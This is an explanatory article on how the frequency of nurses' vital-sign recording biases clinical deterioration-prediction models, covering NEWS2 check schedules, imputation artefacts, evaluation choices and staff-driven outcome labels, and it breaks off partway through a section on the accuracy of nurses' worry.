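# How the frequency of vital-sign recording biases predictions of patient deterioration

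## How vital signs are recorded, and why recording frequency predicts deterioration

Vital signs are basic measurements of how the body is working: breathing rate, blood oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Ward staff take them several times a day, chiefly to catch deterioration early. Deterioration is a serious worsening of a patient's condition in hospital, which researchers usually identify by death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Where staff enter the measurements into an electronic record, each entry is timestamped, and developers can train statistical models on the entries to estimate which patients will deteriorate in the coming hours.

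Staff measure vital signs more often when they suspect that a patient is getting worse. Recording frequency, the number of measurements in a patient's record per unit of time, therefore predicts deterioration even without the measured values. A model that learns this pattern can do well in testing while mostly detecting that a nurse was already worried. This is a serious defect if a hospital wants to find patients its nurses have missed, but it may not matter if the hospital only wants to rank patients by risk, for example to plan intensive-care beds.

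### From one check to the next

An early warning score condenses a set of vital signs into one number. NHS England endorses NEWS2, the December 2017 version of the National Early Warning Score. As the Royal College of Physicians explains in *The National Early Warning Score*, staff give each of the six measurements points according to how far it lies from normal, add the points up, and add two more if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. The total then sets the timetable for the next check, with the minimum frequencies that appear in the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017):

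| NEWS2 score | Minimum frequency of checks | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 in total | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to check more often or call for help |
| 3 on any single measurement | Every hour | The patient's medical team reviews |
| 5–6 in total | Every hour | A clinician competent in acute illness assesses urgently |
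| 7 or more in total | Continuous | A team with critical-care skills assesses as an emergency |

A later supplement, the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), calls for vital signs to be recorded hourly at first when a patient's score has just risen to 5 or 6, and every 30 minutes at first when it has just risen to 7 or above. Clinicians can set a different threshold for an individual patient, such as one whose chronic respiratory failure keeps the score permanently high. The supplement also repeats an older instruction that any concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review, whatever the score.

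So each recorded value helps determine when the next one is recorded, and at several points a nurse's judgment can shorten the wait. *Patterns in the recording of vital signs and early warning scores* (Hands, Reid and colleagues, 2013) describes how nurses in Portsmouth, England, type each set of vital signs into a handheld device, which calculates the score and displays when the next set is due. Readings from continuous monitors do not enter the record automatically, and hospital policy tells staff to type them in at the interval the score sets. Recording frequency on such a ward therefore counts only the readings that staff entered, which can be far fewer than the monitors took.

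In *Safer and more efficient vital signs monitoring protocols*, Briggs, Kostakis and colleagues (2024) timed nursing staff on 16 wards in four English hospitals. Each set of vital signs took an average of 5 minutes and 1 second, including walking to the patient and finding equipment. At that rate, hourly checks on one patient take two hours of staff time a day. No ward has enough staff to check every patient that often, so staff ration their checks, and how often they check a patient helps predict whether that patient will deteriorate.

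### What wards actually record

Most patients have their vital signs taken four to six times a day. Briggs and colleagues studied the records of two large NHS trusts and found a median of 4.1 sets a day in Portsmouth and 4.5 in Oxford. *Description of vital signs data measurement frequency in a medical/surgical unit* (Ghosh, Eshelman and colleagues, 2017) found that staff at a community hospital in Arizona most commonly recorded heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature six times a day, but level of consciousness only once.

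The checks do not fall evenly over the day. Hands and colleagues analysed 950,043 sets from one year in Portsmouth. Staff recorded 13.6% of them between 06:00 and 07:00 and another 8.6% between 21:00 and 22:00, peaks that coincide with the end and the beginning of the nursing night shift. The seven hours from 23:00 to 06:00 make up 29% of the day and held 13% of the sets. Sicker patients did get more frequent checks, though nothing like as frequent as the hospital's protocol required. (The hospital then used ViEWS, a score of the same type as NEWS2.)

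| ViEWS score | Interval in the protocol | Mean interval after a morning check | Mean interval after an evening check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 4 hours | 5.6 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 7–8 | 1 hour | 4.9 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 9 or more | 30 minutes | 4.2 hours | 5.2 hours |

These means probably overstate the typical gap, because Hands and colleagues used the interval that spanned noon or midnight for each patient, and a long interval is more likely than a short one to span any given time. But a ward that recorded vital signs every 30 minutes would have no long intervals to sample, and 31% of the patients scoring 9 or more had no further set recorded for at least six hours after an evening check.

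Ward rounds strongly affect when vital signs are recorded. In *Covariates of individual patient vital sign observation timeliness in hospital wards*, Ironside-Smith, Allen and colleagues studied 770,720 sets of vital signs from 20 wards in south Wales. They found that staff on most wards checked patients in the same two to four daily rounds, even when their prescribed intervals differed. Many patients due for an hourly check waited for the next round. Sicker patients were still checked sooner. Among patients with the same prescribed interval on the same ward, each step up in risk band (scores of 0–3, 4–6, and 7 or more) made the next check 1.78 times as likely to happen at any given moment.

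In the Arizona data, Ghosh and colleagues compared patients who died or moved to a higher level of care with patients who went home. The typical number of daily measurements was about the same in both groups, although oxygen saturation was measured more often in patients who went home, at eight times a day against six. But patients who deteriorated were more likely to have more than 15 measurements in a day. The share of patients with a new measurement also rose over the 24 hours before deterioration, above the level in patients nearing discharge. A burst of measurements would therefore be more useful to a predictive model than a patient's average number of measurements per day.

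Where staff rarely record vital signs, there may be no burst of entries before a patient deteriorates. *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals* reports that, in three hospitals on the Kenyan coast, 70% of 405 patients had no breathing rate recorded for the 24 hours before they deteriorated or died, and 88% had no entry for level of consciousness.

### Why one patient's record fills faster than another's

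A patient's vital signs may be recorded many times because a protocol required it, because someone was worried, or because of routines that have little to do with the patient's risk. A model given only the number of recordings cannot distinguish between these reasons.

When a patient scores 6, the protocol prescribes hourly checks, so the next 24 hours can add up to 24 sets of vital signs to the record. That number depends on local rules as well as on physiology. Briggs and colleagues report that in Portsmouth a score of 5 called for a check every four hours until January 2019 and every hour from February 2019, which raised the prescribed number from 6 to 24 sets a day. Oxford used a different score over those years, with checks due every 12 hours for a score of 0, every four hours for 1 or 2, and every hour for anything higher.

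Nurses often suspect that a patient is deteriorating because of signs that vital-sign charts don't record. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs that make nurses worry, which they sorted into ten groups. Some are slight changes in ordinary measurements. Others include greyer skin, restlessness, a patient who has gone quiet or reports a feeling of doom, a face that "does not look right", and a nurse's conviction that something is wrong without knowing why. A relative's remark that the patient is not himself is a similar cue. Douw and colleagues found that worry could arise with or without a change in vital signs, and Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that many warning systems accept it as grounds for calling for help when the other markers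 look normal.

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) tested this judgment in *The fifth vital sign?* by asking nurses on four units of an American teaching hospital to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, on forms kept outside the medical record. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the risk of transfer to intensive care was higher with a rating of 3 or 4, rising from 0.15% to 2.6% per patient-day. Grouped into three levels, the ratings reached an AUROC of 0.92 for transfer within 24 hours. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result somewhat overstates the nurses' intuition, because they had also seen the vital signs, so their ratings mixed recorded and unrecorded evidence. And when their worry rose to 2 or more during a shift, they nearly always called a doctor or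 other provider, which can itself lead to a transfer. The study also included only 76 transfers. Even so, an AUROC that high, above that of most published early warning scores, would be hard to explain if nurses knew nothing beyond the chart.

When nurses worry about a patient, they record vital signs more often to check their hunch. Romero-Brufau and colleagues cite reviews of earlier research in which nurses had an intuition first and then took vital signs to confirm it. Concern can also lead to more frequent recording under official guidance on suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, lets clinicians raise a patient's risk level above the one that NEWS2 gives if they have another cause for concern (*Evaluating risk of severe illness or death in acute healthcare settings*, 2025). A companion chart, *Managing risk of severe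 illness or death in acute hospital settings*, prescribes a new score every 30 minutes for patients above moderate risk.

Software on the Welsh wards has a checkbox that staff can tick when they are concerned about a patient, which gives a rare direct measurement of how concern affects the timing of checks. Staff ticked it in about 2% of sets of vital signs. Ironside-Smith and colleagues found that a tick made the next check 1.15 times as likely at any given moment, after allowing for the score and the prescribed interval. This effect is small but probably an underestimate, because worried staff can also move a patient onto hourly checks, and comparing patients with the same prescribed interval leaves out that change.

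Staff routinely check patients more closely for a while after an operation. In Portsmouth, the median was 4.36 sets of vital signs a day before surgery and 4.66 after it, but the difference disappeared when Briggs and colleagues excluded the first 48 hours. These extra checks do not indicate that a patient is in danger. Of the admissions that included a visit to the operating theatre, 1.2% ended in death, compared with 4.7% of the rest, no doubt partly because many operations are planned and the patients are fairly well. Staffing can also affect how often vital signs are recorded. Ironside-Smith and colleagues cite earlier research that linked late checks to low nurse numbers, so a patient may have few recorded checks only because the shift was short-staffed.

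Of these causes only suspicion adds information beyond the recorded values. Write V for all the values in the record so far, N for the number of measurements, and D for later deterioration. If staff followed the protocol exactly, V would determine N, and a model that already had V would learn nothing from the count:

P(D | V, N) = P(D | V)

The same equation holds if N also depends on a routine that is unrelated to the patient's risk once V is known, because the routine only adds noise to N. It fails when nurses take extra sets out of suspicion, which rests on cues, U, that are missing from V and are related to D. N then contains some information about what the nurse saw. For example, a patient might score 1 all day and yet have 14 sets of vital signs recorded since the morning. No protocol required them, and unless the patient has just had surgery, the most likely explanation is that someone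 was worried about the patient.

The argument assumes that the model has the whole history of values. Many models receive only the latest set, and for them the number of sets is useful even when a protocol determines it, because it gives a rough indication of earlier scores. For example, a patient who scores 3 now and has had 20 sets recorded since yesterday probably scored much higher in the night. A model that made better use of the earlier values could recover this information without the count, but anything the nurse noticed and didn't write down can reach the model only through the count.

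Clinical judgment can also lead staff to stop recording vital signs. In the Portsmouth data, 4.4% of admissions had no vital signs recorded in the final 24 hours, and 34.9% of these patients died in hospital, compared with 2.4% of the others. They account for two in five of all the deaths. Briggs and colleagues infer that most were on an end-of-life pathway, for which staff stop routine checks. A model trained to predict death can therefore associate missing recordings with higher risk as readily as frequent ones, and in both cases the association reflects a decision that staff had already made.

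### Informative observation, informative presence and temporal leakage

Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, use "observation process" for whatever determines when a measurement happens. On a ward, that includes the protocol and the staff's judgment, routine and workload. Informative presence means that the existence or absence of a measurement carries information about the patient's health. In their example, one patient has a single blood-pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, and another has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to measure it. Informative observation means that the timing or number of measurements carries information about a condition as it develops. Their example is an intensive-care patient who has far more blood-glucose tests than another, probably because that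 patient's glucose was higher and less stable.

Sisk and colleagues distinguish both ideas from ordinary missing data, meaning values that somebody intended to collect. The second patient's blood pressure isn't missing in this sense, because nobody planned to measure it.

Informative observation is usually more relevant to vital signs than informative presence. The systems in Portsmouth and Oxford accept a set of vital signs only when every measurement is included, so a set with a pulse also has a temperature, and only the time between sets varies. Informative presence matters more for blood tests, which many patients never have. "Monitoring-intensity bias" is a useful description of how recording frequency distorts a prediction, but it is not an established term, and a literature search will find more under the other two terms.

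Both phenomena differ from temporal leakage, an error in which a model uses information that did not yet exist or was not yet visible at prediction time (when someone asks the model for a risk estimate). One example is using a discharge code to "predict" an event from three days earlier. Now suppose a model runs at 14:00 and counts nine sets of vital signs since midnight. All nine were already in the record, so the count involves no temporal leakage, but it still reflects the judgment of whoever decided to take nine sets instead of three.

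Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, as part of a wider framework for evaluating clinical models. They list observation frequency among the inputs that can be correctly timed and yet depend on what clinicians already think. Freezing the record at prediction time, the usual remedy for leakage, therefore leaves the measurement count unchanged. A developer can also make both errors, for example by using the average number of measurements per day over the whole stay, including the days after the prediction.

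### A ward of 1,000 patients

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. Staff are already closely watching 40 of those 50, as well as 95 of the 950 patients who will remain stable. A model's only input is a flag that is on for every patient being closely watched.

| | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched closely | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not watched closely | 10 | 855 | 865 |
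| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient from the 50 above a random patient from the 950, with ties counting as half. The model ranks the pair correctly when the flag is on for the first patient and off for the second, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two patients tie when both flags are on, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or both are off, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + (0.08 + 0.18) ÷ 2 = 0.85.

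That is a good result by the usual standards, and the flag looks good on other measures too. Of the 135 patients it picks out, 40 (30%) deteriorate, which is six times the rate for the whole ward. But the model was given no blood pressure or pulse readings, and the staff had already identified those 40 patients before the model flagged them.

The other 865 are the patients the staff could use help with, and 10 of them will deteriorate. The flag is off for all 865, so pairing any of those 10 with any of the 855 who won't deteriorate gives a tie, and the AUROC in this group is exactly 0.5.

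## How recording frequency gets into a model

The flag in the ward example made staff attention an explicit input to the model. Developers seldom do this so directly, and many would say that their model uses only vital signs. Recording frequency can still influence such a model, because it affects how developers fill gaps in the record, the value of a daily maximum, the sequence of recorded events, how often the model makes a prediction, and which patients count as having deteriorated.

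### Counts, gaps and missingness indicators

Some inputs directly describe when or how often staff recorded vital signs. A developer can give a model the number of sets recorded so far, the time since the last set, or a missingness indicator. The indicator is 1 if staff recorded a value in a given period and 0 if they did not.

Suppose a model runs at 10:15 for two patients whose latest recorded pulse is 88. Staff recorded the first patient's vital signs at 08:00, 09:00, 09:30 and 10:00, and the second's only at 06:00. The first patient has four sets of vital signs, the latest from 15 minutes ago, and the second has one, from 4 hours 15 minutes ago. If the model's inputs include the number of sets and the time since the last one, it can give the first patient a much higher risk even if every recorded value is the same.

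Developers often add such inputs to improve accuracy. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues gave their intensive-care sepsis models a missingness indicator for each of 52 inputs, including height and weight. The cardiac-arrest model in *Value of laboratory results in addition to vital signs* uses the timing of laboratory tests for every variable with more than half its values missing.

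Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) describe a common format for laboratory data in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*. The model receives the test result (zero if there was no test), an indicator that distinguishes a true zero from an absent test, and the time between events. They warn that a result often exists because a worried clinician ordered the test, and cite earlier work in which more frequent measurement raised the predicted risk.

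A recorded value can also reflect a clinician's decision. Hardt and colleagues found that a tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 ml was associated with high risk, although 500 ml is normal. This is partly because hospitals measure tidal volume only in patients on a ventilator. But the association persisted among ventilated patients, because clinicians tend to set the ventilator to a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, for the more serious cases, so the recorded value was little guide to the state of the patient's lungs.

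### Filled-in values

Many models cannot accept missing values, so developers fill the gaps with values that nobody measured, which is called imputation. Do and colleagues used a common method: they carried the last recorded value forward or, if there was none, inserted the average from the training data.

Some models can detect that a missing pulse was replaced with the average. Suppose the average pulse in the training data is 83.7. Staff enter pulses as whole numbers, so no recorded pulse is 83.7. A decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about their inputs, can separate pulses between 83.5 and 83.9 from the rest. That group contains only patients with no recorded pulse, and the tree can give them their own risk. Basic logistic regression multiplies each input by a single weight, so it cannot single out one value in the middle of the range. If the other inputs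 are equal, it gives a pulse of 83.7 a risk between those for 83 and 84.

Carried-forward values form runs. Here are six hours of pulse readings for two patients, after imputation:

| | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked once, at 08:00 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Checked every hour | 82 | 79 | 84 | 81 | 85 | 80 |

A real pulse almost never stays at exactly 82 for six readings. Any model can therefore distinguish the two patients by how often staff checked them if it receives several hours of values at once, but not if it receives only the latest pulse.

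XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, doesn't need imputation. At each split, it learns which branch to send patients with a missing value down, so it can use missingness as a predictor even if no one adds an indicator for it.

How much this matters depends on why values are missing. In *Vital signs-based deterioration prediction model assumptions can lead to losses*, Blythe, Parsons and colleagues (2023) examined 5.6 million observations from 342,149 admissions to Australian hospitals. They found that missing vital signs were associated with how often staff observed the patient, how much the vital signs varied, and the patient's level of consciousness. A marker for missing values would therefore carry information about all three.

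Blythe and colleagues then filled the gaps using several common imputation methods and trained two models to predict death in hospital, one using logistic regression and the other XGBoost. The choice of imputation method notably affected discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk) and calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual death rates). Calibration was generally poor, and they doubted whether the differences would matter clinically. How much of the difference came from recording frequency can't be determined from their comparison. One method may do better because the values it fills in are closer to the true ones, or because it leaves the gaps easier to recognise. Some developers choose an imputation method specifically to hide the gaps.

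Other developers discard incomplete sets of observations. Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, reviewed 95 studies and found that this was the most common approach, used in 10 of the 25 development studies that mentioned missing data. It leaves no filled-in values to recognise, but recording habits still determine which observations the model learns from. At the Arizona hospital where staff typically recorded heart rate six times a day and level of consciousness once, a developer who kept only complete sets could lose five of every six sets.

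### Maxima and minima

A summary such as the day's highest heart rate depends on the number of readings as well as the patient's physiology. The highest of many readings tends to be higher than the highest of a few, even in a patient whose condition never changes.

Take a stable patient whose heart-rate readings are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 10. The expected maximum of n readings is

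E(maximum) = 80 + 10 × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.27 for 6 and 1.95 for 24. The expected minimum is the same distance below 80.

| Readings in the day | Expected maximum | Expected minimum | Chance of at least one reading above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 | 74 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 93 | 67 | 13% |
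| 24 | 99 | 61 | 42% |

A patient checked hourly tends to have a higher recorded maximum heart rate, and a lower recorded minimum, than an identical patient checked every 12 hours, because more readings catch more of the extremes. Staff check patients more often when they are worried about them, so a model trained on daily maxima can learn that a maximum of 99 beats per minute is riskier than 86 partly because the higher maximum reflects more frequent checks.

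Real readings from one patient resemble each other, which weakens the effect. If any two readings had a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum would be about 84 beats a minute from 2 readings and 94 from 24, a gap of about 10, compared with nearly 14 with independent readings.

An average does not drift in this way, though it becomes steadier with more readings. The variance carries more information about recording frequency, particularly after imputation. As a baseline, Do and colleagues carried old values forward, then trained logistic regression models on 720 summary inputs, which were the minimum, maximum, mean, median and variance of 48 measurements over the last 4, 8 and 16 hours. If staff enter no new value during a four-hour window, the maximum equals the minimum and the variance is zero, so even logistic regression has an input that tracks how recently staff took a measurement.

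In Blythe and colleagues' data, adding summaries of each patient's earlier vital signs improved discrimination slightly for logistic regression and markedly for XGBoost. The improvement may not come from recording frequency, because the summaries also contain information about how a patient's condition has changed, and XGBoost's decision trees are good at combining them. The size of the gain in AUROC is not enough to tell whether recording frequency contributed.

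A University of Nottingham doctoral thesis, *Recognition of the deteriorating patient*, tested simple summaries of this kind alongside NEWS2. The maximum score in the preceding 24 hours added the most information. This makes clinical sense, because a patient who scored 8 in the night may still be in danger at noon with a score of 3. But a score of 8 also leads to more frequent checks, and each extra check is another chance to record a high score. Taking the maximum of the last four sets of observations keeps the number of readings constant, but those sets span three hours for a patient on hourly checks and 36 hours for one on 12-hourly checks.

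### Sequences of events

Some neural networks receive the patient's record as a sequence of events instead of daily summaries. A recurrent network, the type that Hardt and colleagues used, processes the events in order and updates an internal state after each one. Suppose one patient has 24 pulse readings of 80 in a day and another has two. The network updates its state 24 times for the first patient and twice for the second. If each update can move the state a little further in one direction, the state can track the number of readings even though the count is not an input. Including the time between events as an input also gives the network the spacing of the readings, but removing that input does not change the number of updates.

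Developers can instead divide the record into hourly slots, so that every patient has the same number of steps per day. Do and colleagues did this for their main model, a temporal convolutional network, which detects patterns across neighbouring time slots. The model received missingness indicators for every hour, but even without them it could have detected the runs of identical values created by carrying the last measurement forward.

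It is hard to tell from a model's explanations whether it relies on the timing of measurements. To show clinicians which recent results raised a patient's risk, one method from Hardt and colleagues compares the actual record with an artificial one in which the values have not changed since the clinician last looked. In their example, a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 13:00, 100.2 at 14:00 and 100.9 at 15:00. To explain a rise in risk between 13:30 and 15:00, the artificial record replaces the last two values with 100.1 but keeps all four measurement times, so the comparison does not isolate any effect of timing.

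The method attributes the difference in predicted risk between the two records to the values that changed. Both records contain hourly temperature checks, so any risk the model assigns to frequent checking cancels out. This is reasonable for pointing a doctor to a useful result, but a developer using the method to check whether the model relies on recording frequency would miss that reliance.

### When a prediction is made for every measurement

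Recording frequency affects how often each patient appears in the data, as well as what the model receives about them. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that hospital software can request a prediction on a schedule, such as every 24 hours, or whenever a new result arrives. When new results trigger predictions, staff determine the prediction times, and a dataset built the same way has one row for every set of vital signs.

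Under the NEWS2 timetable, a patient who scores 0 supplies 2 rows a day and a patient who scores 5 supplies 24, so the second patient counts 12 times as much in both training and testing.

To see how this affects the results, suppose that in the ward of 1,000 patients, the closely watched patients have hourly checks and everyone else has 12-hourly checks. Each row for a day is labelled with the patient's eventual outcome, and the model's only input is still the flag for close watching.

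| | One row per patient | One row per set of vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, will deteriorate | 40 | 960 |
| Not watched, will deteriorate | 10 | 20 |
| Watched, will stay stable | 95 | 2,280 |
| Not watched, will stay stable | 855 | 1,710 |
| Share of rows that end in deterioration | 5% | 20% |
| Share of those rows with the flag on | 80% | 98% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Using one row per set changes neither the ward nor the model, but the flag now seems to catch 98% of deterioration, because the ten patients it misses supply only 20 of the 980 relevant rows. The AUROC falls, however, because the 95 watched patients who stay stable now account for 57% of the stable rows, up from 10%, and the flag is wrong about all of them.

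In training, the ten unwatched patients provide 2% of the examples of deterioration, although they are 20% of the patients who deteriorate. If a method minimises the average error over all rows, recognising these patients reduces that error very little. Developers can limit this imbalance by predicting at fixed times, or by giving less weight to each row from a patient with many rows. Do and colleagues used both approaches in their hour-by-hour evaluation, where the weights stop long stays from dominating.

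Studies differ in how many sets of vital signs they use per patient. Gerry and colleagues found that 38% of the 29 studies that developed a score from data used several sets, 52% used one, and the rest were unclear. Among 84 studies that tested an existing score on new data, 27% used several sets and 66% used one, usually the first. Using the first set avoids overcounting patients who are checked often, but it tests the score only near the start of a stay.

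In *Are observation selection methods important when comparing early warning score performance?*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) tested whether the choice of observations matters. They used three methods to measure how well 35 early warning scores predicted death within 24 hours: using all 1,564,143 sets of vital signs, using one random set per stay, and using the set closest to a random moment in each stay. The last method corrects for clusters of frequent checks, since a random moment is no more likely to fall in a busy hour than in a quiet one. *Assessing Early Warning Score Performance*, a summary of the study, reports an average of 21.7 sets per stay, so the first method gave many patients a lot of weight.

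The ranking of the scores hardly changed. NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, came first each time, and only one score, which included the patient's age, changed rank significantly. But AUROCs were higher with one set per stay, and the difference was significant for many scores, including NEWS. The difference is in the same direction as in the ward example, though the abstract gives no cause. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that researchers can use all the sets when comparing scores, if none of the scores includes age.

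That is good evidence for comparing simple scores with one another. It is weaker evidence for comparing AUROCs from studies that selected observations differently. It also doesn't establish how models that use recording frequency as an input would rank. That input is directly tied to how many rows a patient supplies, so such a model could move in the ranking, as the score with age did.

### One result per patient or one per prediction

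Even when a model runs on a fixed schedule, researchers must decide which of its many predictions to test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing them. It uses the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product built into a widely used electronic record system. The study covered 31,951 stays, 1,049 of them involving sepsis, at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but staff did not see the scores, so the model could not affect care.

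For the patient-level evaluation, Tuttle and colleagues kept one score per stay. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. For the prediction-level evaluation, they started two hours after admission. Every hour from then on, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the results across hours.

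| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

When they also silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to avoid overloading staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts blocked useful later ones.

Tuttle and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the patient-level method selects scores. The method requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which nobody knows at the bedside, and it leaves out false alerts for sepsis patients more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, enough for about 19 scores, so they had few chances to reach a high maximum score by chance.

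A gap this large is unusual. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of four hospital systems where the same model scored 0.82–0.92 at the patient level and 0.75–0.85 at the prediction level. A version retrained on local data scored 0.89 and 0.84, respectively. The Boston result may be lower partly because the hour-by-hour method compares patients at the same point in their stay and leaves out the first two hours, when alerts were most common.

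Using each patient's highest score can also distort the result in the opposite direction. Do and colleagues applied a model trained on American intensive-care data to 40,132 stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis had longer records than sepsis patients had before onset, so their highest scores were higher by chance, which lowered the AUROC. After Do and colleagues matched the lengths of the records, the AUROC based on each patient's highest score rose by 0.08. The AUROC was 0.67 with all hourly predictions and no matching, and 0.61 with a single prediction six hours before onset.

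Both models calculated scores at set times, so these differences come from length of stay and the selection of scores, not from recording frequency. But more frequent recording can raise a patient's highest score, just as it can raise the daily maximum heart rate. If a hospital calculates a score each time staff enter vital signs, a patient checked hourly has 24 chances a day to reach a high score, while a patient checked every 12 hours has two. Keeping only the highest score per patient gives every patient equal weight, but recording frequency still affects that score.

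The AUROC alone also does not show how many alerts are false. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, point out that deterioration occurs on only about 2 in 100 patient-days. At that rate, a score can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alerts.

### Staff decisions as outcomes

The least visible route is through the outcome the model learns to predict, such as transfer to intensive care. Staff transfer a patient only if they have noticed a problem, and they are more likely to notice one when they check the patient often. Recording frequency can therefore predict transfer even when it is unrelated to how ill patients are.

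In a hypothetical example, two groups of 50 patients are equally sick, but one is checked hourly and the other less often, only because their wards have different routines. In each group, 20 patients need intensive care. Staff notice and transfer 16 of them in the group checked hourly and 8 in the other. The need is 40% in both groups, but the transfer rates are 32% and 16%, so a model trained on transfers would predict twice the risk for patients checked hourly.

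In the earlier notation, with D for deterioration and T for transfer, P(D | V, N) = P(D | V) can hold even when P(T | V, N) = P(T | V) does not. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the test would also use transfer as the outcome. If the model flagged the 12 patients in the second half who needed intensive care and never got it, they would count as false alarms unless the outcome also included later death or cardiac arrest.

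Many studies reduce this dependence by predicting death. Gerry and colleagues found that 79% of the studies testing existing scores used death as an outcome, 26% used unplanned admission to intensive care, and 20% used a combination of the two. Combinations can lean heavily on staff decisions. In *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration*, a patient counts as having deteriorated after any of four events:

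- an unplanned direct transfer to intensive care
- a call to the medical emergency team, followed by intensive care within 12 hours
- an urgent operation, followed by intensive care
- an unexpected death

Of the outcomes, only death can occur without a decision by staff. Two investigators reviewed the deaths and transfers, with a third to settle disagreements. This review can exclude transfers unrelated to deterioration, but it still misses patients who stayed on the ward when they should have gone to intensive care.

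*Value of laboratory results in addition to vital signs* argues for using unexpected cardiac arrest as the outcome because, unlike a transfer, it is always objective and always requires treatment. It is a better outcome in this respect, but care still affects it, since staff who notice a problem early may prevent the arrest. Death has a similar weakness, since many of the Portsmouth patients who died were probably already receiving end-of-life care.

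Sepsis labels depend on staff even more directly. In the Boston study, a patient had sepsis only if staff had ordered both a culture of a body fluid and antibiotics, and a short score of organ function had worsened by at least two points. The developers of the Epic model trained it on the same definition. Do and colleagues had no culture data from Berlin, so they inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Under either definition, a patient whose infection nobody suspects counts as not having sepsis. Staff must also take the measurements for the organ-function score to show any worsening.

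## The case for using recording frequency as a signal

The main argument for using recording frequency as an input is that it may alert doctors to a worry the nurse already has. Its best-known advocates are Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, and the team that built CONCERN, an early warning score based on how nurses document their care. They argue that nurses often notice trouble before the vital signs change, and then check the patient more often. Doctors seldom see this pattern, but a model can find it and show it to the whole care team. Sisk and colleagues also recommend that developers make use of informative observation.

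In the ward of 1,000 patients, the value of the flag depends on who receives it. A doctor who knows only that 50 of the 1,000 will deteriorate should put each patient's risk at 5%. If the doctor learns that nurses are watching a patient closely, the risk rises to 30% (40 of 135). If they are not, it falls to 1.2% (10 of 865). The nurses learn nothing, because they already know whom they are watching. In the earlier notation, where V is the recorded values, N the number of measurements and U the cues that only the nurse has seen:

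- for a doctor who has seen only the chart, P(D | V, N) ≠ P(D | V)
- for the nurse, P(D | V, U, N) = P(D | V, U)

Doctors have several reasons for missing what nurses record. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the protocol for a trial of the score, note that doctors often have patients on several wards and little time to read nurses' entries. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. According to Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, electronic records offer nothing as visible, and other staff rarely look at the comments that nurses attach to individual readings.

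The argument works only if nurses' worry is accurate and is not reaching people who could act on it.

### How often nurses are right, and whether doctors know

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the American study in which nurses rated their worry from 0 to 4 over 31,159 patient-shifts. Romero-Brufau and colleagues had three reviewers examine 492 cases in which a nurse gave a rating of 3 or 4, or a rating of 2 and asked a provider (usually a junior doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) to come. The reviewers, who did not know the ratings, confirmed that the patient was deteriorating in 380 cases (77%). Nurses with more than a year's experience were right 79% of the time, and newer nurses 68%. The risk of transfer to intensive care after a rating of 4 was 5.8% per patient-day, against a baseline of 0.15%.

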